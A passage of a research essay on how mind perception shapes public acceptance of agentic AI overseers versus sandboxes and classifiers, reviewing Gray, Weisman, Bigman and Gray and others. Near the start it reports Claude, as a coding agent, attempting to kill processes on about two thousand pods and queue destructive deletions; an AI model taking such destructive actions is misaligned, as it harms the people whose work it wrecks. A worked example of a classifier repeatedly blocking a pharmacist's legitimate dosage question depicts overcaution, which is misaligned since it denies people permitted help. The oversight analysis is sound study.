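# Mind perception and public acceptance of agentic and rule-based AI oversight

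## What is mind perception, and what kinds of AI oversight are being compared?

Mind perception is the judgement that something has mental capacities, such as thinking, planning or feeling pain, whether or not it has them. Psychologists have studied how people judge the minds of animals, infants, companies, God and, more recently, AI systems. This matters for AI safety because developers have several ways of keeping an AI from doing harm, and some look much more like a mind at work than others.

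Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the company's AI model, Claude, was working as a coding agent. Claude tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of processors. There are two quite different ways to stop that. A supervising AI could read the commands, judge them dangerous and cancel them. Or the coding agent could run inside a fixed limit. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one, a "sandbox", which sets boundaries in advance on the files and network connections within Claude's reach. If the sandbox allows no connection to those machines, the commands simply fail, and nothing has judged them. Either way the training jobs survive. (In the event a trained classifier flagged the commands,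 and it fits neither description neatly.)

The hypothesis is that people accept the fixed limit more readily than the supervising AI because they see less agency in the limit. Agency here means the perceived capacity to think, plan, control oneself and act on intentions. People might instead prefer a fixed limit because it is predictable or because it treats every user alike. They might also see less agency in it and not care, or even prefer the supervisor because they expect something that can weigh the circumstances to make fewer stupid mistakes. The evidence therefore has to show a preference for the fixed limit, a difference in perceived agency, and a link between the two. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's decision to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well, doesn't predict which option people will prefer, since both are machines.

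### Two dimensions of mind, or three

Much of the research on how people see minds in machines goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The paper analysed 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters, including adults, a five-year-old girl, an infant, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single question. Respondents who chose the survey on pain, for example, compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Other surveys covered seventeen more capacities, such as hunger, planning and self-control, and six personal judgements, such as which character more deserved punishment for causing a death.

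Averaging the answers gave every character a score on each capacity. Factor analysis shows whether a few underlying dimensions can summarise these scores. It starts from correlations. If the characters that score high on fear also score high on hunger and pain, and the low scorers are low on all three, then one dimension can summarise all three capacities. The analyst extracts the dimension that accounts for the most variation, then a second one for what remains, and stops when another dimension would explain less variation than a single capacity contributes. Each capacity contributes one unit of variance, so there are eighteen units to explain. The first dimension accounted for 15.85 of them, or 88 per cent, and the second for 1.46, or 8 per cent.

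The analyst then rotates the two axes so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. A capacity's loading is how strongly it goes with an axis. In the table that Gray and colleagues published, hunger has a loading of 0.97 on the first axis and 0.15 on the second, while self-control has 0.18 and 0.97. They named the first axis Experience, and it covered eleven capacities, mostly feelings. The second, Agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The split of 88 to 8 per cent describes the axes before rotation, so it doesn't mean that agency is a minor dimension. Squaring and adding the published loadings gives the two rotated dimensions about 48 per cent of the variance each.

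Respondents rated adult humans high on both dimensions. They saw God as having a great deal of agency but little experience, although 70 per cent of them were Christian and a different sample might have rated God differently. They saw the infant as having feelings but little agency. According to the summary by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Kismet's agency was rated between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience was rated about the same as a dead person's.

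Gray and colleagues also found that other judgements about the thirteen characters correlated with the two dimensions, which is the main reason the hypothesis about oversight is plausible. Deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. If people hold things responsible in proportion to the agency they see in them, they might blame and resent a supervising AI for blocking their work when they wouldn't blame or resent a sandbox. This is an extrapolation, because the 2007 study didn't ask people to rate an overseer.

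Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part conclusion premature because each respondent had compared characters on only one capacity and so didn't have to think about how the capacities relate to one another. If people who ranked the characters on joy produced much the same ranking as people who ranked them on pain, that would help show how people think dogs, robots and infants differ, but it wouldn't show that anyone thinks of joy and pain as belonging together.

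So they reversed the task and had each participant judge one character (two side by side in one of the four studies) on 40 capacities. The first three studies used only a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and that disagreement shows which capacities people tend to attribute together. The fourth study used 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. All four studies produced the same three clusters. The "body" cluster included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. The "heart" cluster included embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint. The "mind" cluster included seeing, remembering, communicating, making choices and working toward a goal. Agency did not form a single cluster, since its original items split between heart and mind. Having free will, which sounds highly agentic, fell in the body cluster with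 hunger and pain.

When Weisman and colleagues reran the original procedure, they found the same two dimensions, so both results stand. They suggest that people use agency and experience to tell beings apart, and body, heart and mind to organise mental life. Choosing between a supervising AI and a sandbox means comparing two things, so the older framework is the natural starting point. But "less agency" may be too coarse to describe what people react to. Participants in these studies readily said that robots could see and sense temperatures, while denying that they had free will or a sense of right and wrong. Someone might be comfortable with an overseer that works toward a goal and uncomfortable with one that seems to have a will, and a single agency score would hide the difference.

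Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions mind perception has. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, pointed out that several of the 2007 capacities load almost equally on both dimensions (thought has loadings of 0.68 and 0.73) and that the agency set combines dissimilar capacities, such as planning, memory and emotion recognition. With larger pools of capacities, Malle also found three dimensions, though not quite the same three: one for feelings, one for moral and mental self-regulation, and one for perceiving, remembering and communicating. Agency was again split in two. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had students rate 40 or more entities, but on far fewer capacities. A single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed mind, explained 80 to 85 per cent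 of the variance. The number of dimensions found seems to depend heavily on how many capacities and how many kinds of entity a study includes. Researchers still use the terms agency and experience, for instance in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), and much of the evidence about AI is reported in those terms.

### How much agency people see in current AI

Kismet, a machine with a face and a babbling voice, came long before ChatGPT and other chatbots based on large language models. The broadest comparison of newer systems is by Ladak and colleagues, who had 975 US adults each rate about half of 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency, one on making plans and working towards goals and the other on self-control. Two more, on pain and pleasure, measured experience. An adult human scored 94 on agency and a rock scored 4. The fourteen AIs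 scored from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. All fourteen scored below an ant on agency, and ChatGPT scored no higher than the rock on experience.

Ladak and colleagues measure the size of such differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If people rate a fixed limit at 60 for acceptability and a supervising AI at 50, and individual ratings typically stray 20 points from the average, then d is 10/20, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even when the difference is large, the two groups' scores overlap considerably. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 71 per cent of the time at a d of 0.8 and about 56 per cent at 0.2, compared with 50 per cent if the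 groups did not differ.

Every AI scored higher on agency than the rock and the plate by a large margin. The gaps among the AIs were mostly narrower, and even Cicero led ChatGPT by only a small margin. If people class a sandbox with rocks and plates, they will see much less agency in it than in a supervising AI, and that difference could plausibly drive acceptance. If they class both as AI, they may see very little difference. The ratings don't show how people class a sandbox, because the list of entities included no filter or limit of any kind. The closest entity was a hard drive, and most of the AIs scored higher than it by at least a medium margin.

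The scores also depend on the questions asked. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, surveyed 529 people and found that they rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots on a factor called Thinking. People probably believe, roughly, that ChatGPT thinks well but has few plans and little self-control, which would explain how it could also score below an ant in the other study. In both studies, people attributed little experience to ChatGPT.

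Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, put the same four questions to 199 mock jurors about the AI systems they use in daily life. Two thirds answered zero to both questions on experience. Answers to the two agency questions were less consistent with each other (reliability of 0.60) than answers to the experience questions (0.92). The agency questions had been more reliable (0.83) when Ladak's participants rated everything from plates to people. This is roughly what one would expect from Weisman's criticism, which implies that ratings of planning and self-control correlate more strongly when people compare very different beings than when everybody is thinking about the same sort of thing.

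The mock jurors also apportioned fault in stories where an AI had contributed to some harm. Those who saw more agency in their everyday AI were hardly more inclined to blame the AI in the story (a correlation of 0.12, not distinguishable from zero). This correlation isn't directly comparable with the 0.82 from 2007, because it compares people, who were rating AI systems other than the one in the story, while the 2007 figure compares thirteen characters with one another. The hypothesis about oversight concerns differences between systems, so the 2007 kind of comparison is more relevant to it. Still, a personal tendency to see agency in AI seems to predict rather little.

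### Agency that a system has, is said to have, and seems to have

So far, "agency" has meant the agency that people perceive. Engineers also use the word for a property of the system itself, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that they use it more loosely than psychologists do when describing humans. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) reports that there is no accepted definition of an AI agent and uses four properties, each a matter of degree: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how, affects the world with little human mediation, acts as if pursuing an objective, and makes and carries out plans over many steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates goal-directedness with a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to predict human text has no such preference, even if it writes fluently.

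An agentic overseer, in the technical sense, is an AI that supervises people or other AI systems by pursuing a goal and choosing its own actions. A non-agentic safeguard is a technical limit, filter, check or shut-off that constrains behaviour without pursuing goals of its own.

Neither definition includes how people perceive the system. A chess program has goals, but people may see it as just a calculator. Malle notes that eyes, self-propelled motion and well-timed responses are enough to convince infants that something is an agent, and none of these requires a goal. So people could perceive even a plain shut-off as an agent, given the right cues.

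A company may advertise a product as an autonomous guardian or as a filter, and an experimenter can show participants either description without changing the system. These descriptions do not reliably produce the expected perceptions. Stone varied whether a news story presented language models in human-like or computational terms, and this had no effect on the mental capacities that people ascribed to them. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), however, describing an AI as sentient also made people see it as more autonomous. An experiment that varies only the wording, without measuring how much agency participants perceive, therefore can't show that perceived agency caused any effect it finds.

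### Agentic is not the opposite of rule-based

A second confusion, between lacking agency and following rules, is harder to spot because it is part of ordinary usage. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts agentic AI with "earlier forms of automated or rule-based systems", as if a system without agency had to run on rules. But a system can either have discretion, meaning that it judges each case as it comes, or follow rules fixed in advance, whether or not it pursues goals.

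| | Discretionary | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic overseer | An AI told to prevent damage, which decides for itself what to investigate and when to step in | An AI that plans its own inspections but may halt work only on grounds listed in a written code |
| Non-agentic safeguard | A trained classifier that assesses each command for danger | A sandbox that fixes which files and servers a program can reach |

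The check that caught Claude's mass deletion belongs in the lower left cell. It assesses each command and allows or blocks it. It does not plan, and after a block Claude looks for another approach. But no one wrote a full list in advance of what it will block. Real products also combine oversight from different cells. According to Anthropic, fixed permission rules apply before the classifier, the classifier never approves certain categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and control returns to the human user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

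A free-ranging supervisor and a sandbox sit diagonally opposite each other in the table, so they differ in two ways. If people prefer the sandbox, they may be responding to its lack of agency or to knowing beforehand what it will do. Separating these explanations requires a comparison within one column, such as a supervisor bound by a written code against a sandbox, or a supervisor with discretion against a classifier. The second comparison is the tougher test, because both systems make judgements and people may well see some agency in the classifier too.

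### Four measures of acceptance

Acceptance can also mean several things. A person can judge it permissible for a company to put a supervising AI in charge of its systems, be willing to live or work under such an AI, comply with it once it is there, or support a law that makes it compulsory. A result on one of these measures may not hold for the others. It is easy to call an arrangement permissible when it applies only to other people, while willingness also depends on one's own convenience and privacy. Compliance is behaviour, so penalties and habit affect it along with opinion. Support for a law concerns what should bind everybody, including people one trusts less than oneself, so someone can favour a compulsory limit and still resent it in their own work.

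Continued use of a system is poor evidence that people respect its safeguards, as figures from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, show. The tool's older safeguard asked users to approve commands one at a time. Developers kept using the tool with this safeguard, which is a form of acceptance, but they approved 97 per cent of the requests. At some point, 62 per cent of developers had bypassed the checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. In a separate trial, Anthropic inserted one plainly dangerous command into the requests shown to 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. These are Anthropic's own figures, published to justify replacing the older safeguard, and impatience explains them at least as well as mind perception does.

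Compliance is also hard to compare when one of the options is a fixed limit, because nobody can disobey a limit they cannot exceed. A simple count of disobedience will therefore favour the sandbox over the supervisor, whatever people think of either. A fairer measure is whether people try to avoid the limit, such as by switching it off, asking for an exemption or moving the work elsewhere. In Claude Code, for example, a user who wants an action that the classifier never approves has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

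## When do people see an automated safeguard as an agent?

People usually judge whether something is an agent by how it behaves, because they seldom know how it works. Users may see a filter as trying to stop them even if it has no goals. Psychologists have identified several cues that lead people to attribute agency, and some are present whenever a safeguard blocks someone.

### Movement, and a door that never moved by itself

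Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked the women only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, while the other 33 described the shapes as living beings, mostly people. Nineteen told a connected story, such as two men fighting over a woman. The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar.

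The shapes had no faces, so the impression came from how they moved, and timing mattered a great deal. When the large triangle rushed up to the small one and stopped just as the small one moved off in the same direction, viewers saw the large triangle hit the small one. When the film ran backwards, they saw the small triangle hit the large one.

The door is the part of the film most like a safeguard. It moved only when one of the shapes was touching it, and viewers always saw the shape as moving the door. Heider and Simmel expected viewers to see the door as moving the triangle if the door had moved on its own elsewhere in the film and the triangle never had. In one scene the large triangle could not get out of the house, and viewers usually held the small triangle responsible for locking it in.

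A sandbox is much like that door. It does nothing until a program runs into it, so people might treat it as part of the surroundings and look for an agent elsewhere, perhaps in the company that put it there. A classifier that allows one command and blocks the next is more like a door that moves by itself. The analogy is loose because the women were watching from outside and were not confined themselves.

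### Predicting a machine by supposing that it wants something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which Theriault and Young illustrate in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*. Someone who takes the physical stance uses physics, for example to predict where a struck billiard ball will roll. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what a thing is for, and so expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time, whatever is inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance supposes that the thing has goals and works out what a rational agent with those goals would do. A novice playing a chess computer can't follow its circuits or its program, but can predict its moves to some extent by supposing that it wants to win.

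People can take the intentional stance toward a computer without believing that it really thinks. A user who complains that "the filter doesn't want me to see this" may be using shorthand, and if asked might deny that the filter wants anything. The intentional stance is also narrower than anthropomorphism, which, as *The Intentional Stance Test-2* points out, covers any attribution of human characteristics, including seeing faces in clouds.

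People can switch stances when a machine surprises them. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, knew that IBM's computer Deep Blue based its early play on an archive of past games, and he exploited this by choosing rare openings. Then, in the first game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue made a suicidal rook move that he couldn't explain. According to Theriault and Young, this shook him, and he later accused IBM of secretly letting a grandmaster make some of the moves. The rook move came from a bug that made the program pick a move at random after it failed to settle on one.

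A surprise can also push people away from seeing an agent. When an alarm clock stops working, its owner may think of taking it apart, which is a move to the physical stance. How people react may depend on whether they can look inside the system. Kasparov couldn't inspect Deep Blue during a game, and most users can't inspect a filter, but an engineer can often find the cause of a failed connection in a log. If this is right, the same safeguard could look like a mechanism to the staff who maintain it and like an opponent to the people it stops. This explanation is a conjecture, and the chess story is only an anecdote.

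### Unpredictable machines

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007) that three factors determine when people anthropomorphise. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, which a face or a first-person voice would increase. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand one's surroundings and deal with them effectively. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company.

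The evidence that lonely people anthropomorphize more has weakened. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study that had linked the two and did not find enough evidence to support the link. This hardly affects safeguards, because people don't turn to a filter for company. Effectance, the need to understand and predict what happens, matters more here, because a person whose work has just stopped for no obvious reason badly wants to know why.

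*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) summarises five experiments in which Waytz and colleagues (2010) tested whether people attribute more mind to unpredictable machines. In the first, participants who reported more computer malfunctions also attributed more mind to their computers. This is only a correlation, and people who already think of their computer as wilful may remember more of its failures. Three further experiments therefore compared predictable and unpredictable gadgets and robots, and in all three participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain regions associated with thinking about minds were also more active when participants judged the unpredictable machines.

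The remaining experiment varied people's motive to predict what robots would do. Participants watched videos of robots that paused partway through an action. For example, a robot that had cleared the dishes from a table might next put them in the drawers or on the counter. Some participants earned money for predicting correctly, while others just read the two possibilities. The paid group rated the robots higher on traits such as having a mind of their own, intentions and desires. Both groups saw the same robots, so the difference must come from the wish to predict them. Waytz reports the direction of these results but not their size, so it is unclear how much unpredictability matters compared with other cues.

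Control seems to have a similar effect. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003), which Waytz also describes, an electromagnet moved marbles. Participants who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who didn't did so significantly more often. A developer who configures a sandbox is in much the same position as the participants who operated the magnet, unlike a colleague who only runs into the sandbox.

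Perceived agency may not always make a safeguard less welcome, because it may also make the safeguard seem easier to understand. Waytz and colleagues also had people write about a puppy, a robot, a mobile alarm clock and some moving shapes, describing two of them in human terms and two objectively. The writers felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* accordingly treats the relationship as possibly two-way, with unpredictability leading people to see a mind and seeing a mind making the thing feel more predictable. Someone who thinks of a filter as an overcautious clerk might resent it, but might also find it less baffling than an unexplained error.

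### Bad outcomes

People also look for an agent when something goes badly for them. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), Morewedge had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and then judge whether their partner was a human or a computer. They more often chose human when the offer was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good. The difference persisted in a second experiment, where the human partners had no financial stake, which suggests that participants weren't just assuming that humans are greedier than computers.

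Two more experiments used gambles that participants knew were equally likely to end in a win or a loss. Participants judged whether another person, who had nothing to gain, had influenced the result, and they inferred such influence most often after losses. According to *When Bad Things Happen*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research for a general audience, this was true whether or not participants had expected to lose. So a bad outcome seems to be a cue for inferring an agent's influence, separate from surprise.

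These experiments apply only partly to safeguards. Morewedge's participants were judging whether a person was involved, not how much mind a machine has. Similarly, a blocked user might suspect that somebody at the company had targeted the request. The user could then feel thwarted by an agent without rating the filter any higher on agency, and a study that measured only perceptions of the filter would miss this.

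An experiment with infants comes closer, because the obstacle is a mechanical device. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed 40 six-month-olds a toy horse struggling to open a box. For half of the infants, a mechanical claw helped lift the lid, and for the other half, it pushed the lid shut. All of them then watched the claw repeatedly grasp one of two toys, usually until they lost interest, after which the toys swapped places. An infant who thinks the claw wants a particular toy should look longer when it grasps the other toy than when it follows the first toy to its new place. Of the 20 infants who had seen the claw shut the box, 16 looked longer when it grasped the other toy, compared with 9 of the 20 who had seen it help.

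In a second experiment, another claw replaced the horse, so there was no agent to thwart, and the pattern disappeared (eleven and nine out of twenty). This suggests that the pattern depended on the thwarted goal rather than the slamming lid. The evidence is fairly weak, though. The difference between the two experiments was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09), and Hamlin and Baron added infants to the first experiment after looking at the initial results, which raises the chance of a false positive.

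Together with the work on unpredictable machines, these results suggest that people may mistake a non-agentic safeguard for an agent when it blocks them. Users notice a filter mainly when it stops a request, often without warning, so they experience it mostly through bad outcomes, many of them unexpected. An agentic overseer that never steps in may also go unnoticed. These are inferences, since none of the experiments used a filter.

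### One blocked request

Suppose a pharmacist is writing a leaflet about accidental overdoses and asks an AI assistant how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult. The assistant answered the same question about ibuprofen the day before, but this time a trained classifier blocks the request and the screen shows "I'm not comfortable helping with that." The pharmacist rewords the question and the classifier blocks it again, then rewords it once more and gets an answer.

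Suppose instead that the company had already published a rule that the public version of the assistant gives no overdose thresholds for any medicine or user. The filter follows this rule, and the on-screen notice quotes it.

| Cue | Without a stated rule | With a stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome | The pharmacist can't finish the leaflet | Still present |
| Unpredictability | Ibuprofen went through and paracetamol didn't | Mostly gone, because the pharmacist could have foreseen the block |
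| Response to the user's moves | The block comes at once, and rewording changes the result | The timing is the same, but rewording makes no difference |
| Human-like voice | The message uses "I" and mentions a feeling | Gone, because the notice quotes the rule |
| Lack of control | The pharmacist can't adjust the filter | Still present, though the pharmacist can plan around it |

The rule removes the surprise and the voice, which are probably the easiest cues for a company to change. It still leaves the leaflet unfinished and may draw attention to whoever wrote the rule.

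Knowing the rule also gives users an explanation for a filter's consistency other than agency. Hamlin and Baron list several signs that infants take as evidence of agency, including reaching the same end from different angles. A filter that blocked every version of the pharmacist's question would fit that description, and could seem determined to withhold the answer. So making a filter more consistent does not by itself make it look less like an agent.

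This assumes that the filter follows the rule. A sandbox can follow it because the rule is the set of boundaries the sandbox enforces. But the company can describe a trained classifier's behaviour only approximately, and a block outside that description may surprise people more than if the company had promised nothing.

### How much mind people see in current AI

Surveys from 2026 suggest that people are divided about whether AI systems have purposes of their own. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults in April to rate eight statements about the most advanced AI agents they knew of. Most (63.5 per cent) agreed that current agents have social intelligence. The statement that agents "act with purpose and follow their own intentions" had the lowest average rating, 2.94 on a five-point scale, and answers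 were split almost evenly among agreement, disagreement and neutral.

In the survey, people who saw more social intelligence in AI were also more willing to use the socially intelligent services (a correlation of 0.40). A general dislike of mind-like machines would produce the opposite pattern. But the services were helpers, such as a robot that gives directions in a hospital, and people may well want more of a mind in a helper than in something that can stop them.

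Banks and Li, in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, surveyed 46 people recruited at fairs, shops and similar places. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. The agency score is slightly above the midpoint, whereas Ladak and colleagues found that people rate every AI below an ant. The questions probably explain much of this difference, since Banks and Li used the older and broader set from Gray and colleagues, which includes memory and communication, and chatbots visibly remember and communicate. The low experience score matches the earlier surveys, but people don't necessarily expect AI to stay that way. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and the public both gave higher estimates for later dates, and their estimates for 2100 were close.

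People vary widely around the averages. Individual agency scores in Banks and Li's small sample ranged from 1.29 to 6.14, almost the whole scale. Scores also depend on the system being rated, but the averages Ladak and colleagues found for different AIs were much closer together.

When people make the judgement may matter most for safeguards. Reviewing earlier research, Banks and Li note that the same person may see a mind in an AI in one situation and deny it in another. They also note that people fall back on mental explanations of machines especially when their attention is strained, and that people's behaviour during an interaction can suggest they perceive more of a mind than they will say. Participants in these surveys were answering questions about AI in general, while no safeguard was blocking them. If the experiments on unpredictability and bad outcomes apply to filters, the pharmacist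 would give a higher agency score just after the second block than in a survey the week before.

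## Do people object to machine decisions because machines lack a mind?

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), which reports the best-known experiments on the subject, found that people would rather leave life-and-death decisions to humans. The less agency people saw in a decision-maker, the less acceptable they found it for that decision-maker to decide. These results suggest the opposite of the hypothesis, which implies that people will accept a safeguard more readily the less agency they see in it.

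Bigman and Gray argue that people treat a mind as a qualification for making moral decisions. Few people would let a young child decide whether a prisoner goes free, because the child lacks the agency to weigh the alternatives and foresee the consequences. Experience may matter too, since someone who feels neither pain nor pity may seem unfit to decide how much others should suffer. People see machines as having too little agency and too little experience. They may not blame or resent a sandbox for blocking them, but they may also think that something that can't deserve blame for a decision shouldn't make it.

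### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In the first study, about 240 people in the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that an autonomous computer program would. Participants then rated on five-point scales whether this was appropriate, whether the driver or program should be the one to decide, and whether that driver or program should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into one permissibility score, which they also used for other decisions.

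| Decision | Human | Machine | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, outcome unknown | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole, outcome unknown | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The driving and parole studies left the outcome open, so participants may have expected the machine to decide badly. The surgery studies address this by stating the outcome. A boy called Jason has a damaged spinal cord, and an operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents in time. In some versions a doctor decides to operate, and in others a computer system called HealthComp does. Participants found it less permissible for HealthComp to make the decision than for the doctor, both when Jason died and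 when he recovered.

In the version where Jason dies, the text described HealthComp as totally lacking compassion and the doctor as having plenty, which more or less gave participants a reason to object. Bigman and Gray left these descriptions out of the version where he recovers and out of the drone study in the table, and the gap remained. In another drone experiment, with about 460 people, a successful strike raised permissibility ratings for both the officer and the machine but did not reliably narrow the gap between them.

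### How much of the objection runs through perceived mind

Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the objection perceived agency and experience could explain. In their parole study, participants read that either a state committee or a supercomputer called CompNet would make parole decisions. They rated the decider on six capacities for agency and six for experience, and then rated permissibility.

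Bigman and Gray first estimated the total effect of the decider on permissibility. They coded the machine, CompNet, as 1 and the committee as -1, so each coefficient is half the difference between the groups, and the gap of about 1.6 points in permissibility becomes a total effect of -0.80. They then estimated the effect of the decider on perceived mind. CompNet scored 2.73 for agency against the committee's 3.88, an effect of -0.57, and 1.20 for experience against the committee's 3.70, an effect of -1.25.

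The analyst then estimates how strongly permissibility rises with perceived agency when the decider and perceived experience stay the same. In the parole study, the published results imply a rise of about 0.68 points for each point of agency. Multiplying the difference in perceived agency, -0.57, by 0.68 gives an effect of -0.39 through agency. The same calculation for experience gives -0.09. Subtracting both from the total effect of -0.80 leaves -0.32 unexplained. Perceived agency therefore accounts for about half of the objection, perceived experience for a tenth, and something else for 40 per cent.

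The published figures for agency and experience in the parole analysis may have been swapped. The standard error, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is, is 0.13 for agency and 0.04 for experience. In all five of the other analyses that compare a human with a machine, experience has the larger standard error, which is expected because humans and machines differ much more on experience than on agency. If the figures were swapped, agency would explain only about a tenth of the parole result.

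The direction of the effect is the same without the parole study, though. In the other five analyses, the indirect effect through perceived agency ranges from -0.10 to -0.33 and is always distinguishable from zero. It makes up roughly a sixth of the total effect in one drone study and about nine tenths in the analysis where Jason recovers. Lower perceived agency went with lower permissibility every time, the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis.

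### Three attempts to make the machine acceptable

Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the objection. They first asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Only 4 chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor advised by HealthComp. Most people were therefore willing to involve the machine as long as a human made the final decision.

Bigman and Gray then tried to make the machine seem more capable of experience. Some participants heard HealthComp say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, while others heard it claim in an expressive voice to have them. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility hardly moved (2.29 and 2.43). The mediation analysis suggested that two effects cancelled out. Participants who heard the expressive voice saw more agency and experience in the machine, which was associated with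 higher permissibility. Once the analysis accounted for these perceptions, the expressive voice itself had a negative effect. Something about the more mind-like machine evidently put people off. Bigman and Gray suggest that people found a machine with feelings uncanny, but this is a guess.

Greater expertise made HealthComp more acceptable only when participants compared it side by side with a doctor. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate rose to 95 per cent and the doctor's stayed at 75, 72 per cent chose it. But when separate groups each rated a single decider, with the average doctor's success rate given for reference, a higher success rate made no measurable difference to permissibility ratings. Similarly, a survey about oversight that asks people to choose between a supervising AI and a sandbox may draw their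 attention to differences they would overlook if they saw only one of them.

### Why this doesn't settle the matter

Bigman and Gray randomly assigned who made the decision, but not how much mind participants saw in the decider. The link between perceived mind and permissibility is therefore a correlation, and participants may have credited a decider with more mind because they approved of it. This is more likely in the surgery and drone studies, where participants rated permissibility before mind. Participants also attributed more mind to the decider when a drone strike succeeded than when it failed.

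Another experiment avoids the problem, but only for a human decision maker. Bigman and Gray had 485 people read about a Colonel Jones who orders a risky drone strike, and randomly varied whether the text described him as high or low in agency and in experience. Permissibility was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency (d just under 0.5), and experience had a similar effect. So how much agency people see in a decision maker can change whether they think he should decide. But a colonel with little capacity to think or plan is bad at his job. A sandbox doesn't need that capacity to work as intended, so the result may not carry over to things that nobody expects to think.

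The comparison is also between a human and a machine, whereas the choice in oversight is between agentic and rule-based AI. Humans differ from machines in more than agency. A doctor, for instance, can explain herself to the parents or lose her licence. Such differences may account for the part of the effect that perceived mind doesn't explain. And even if people prefer a human to a machine partly because the human has more agency, they may not prefer the machine with the most agency.

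The cases are also extreme, since Bigman and Gray deliberately chose dilemmas in which someone's life or liberty is at stake. They say they didn't test whether people object equally to machines making decisions with no moral content. A standing limit on which files a program can open involves no dilemma when it operates, and usually nobody's life is at stake.

### Describing the same machine as more or less of an agent

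In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) varied how much agency people saw in a machine. They recruited 719 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 625. Each participant read a short description of "Alice", who was either a human or a machine. Four versions of the machine combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Everyone then read the same nine stories about Alice. For example, she digs up a grave by accident, plagiarises song lyrics, or swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional her action was in each story.

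Zhang and colleagues fitted equations that predict wrongness from harm and intention, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Low-agency machine: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.38 × harm + 0.222 × intention
- High-agency machine: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.215 × harm + 0.222 × intention + 0.31 × harm × intention
- Human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention

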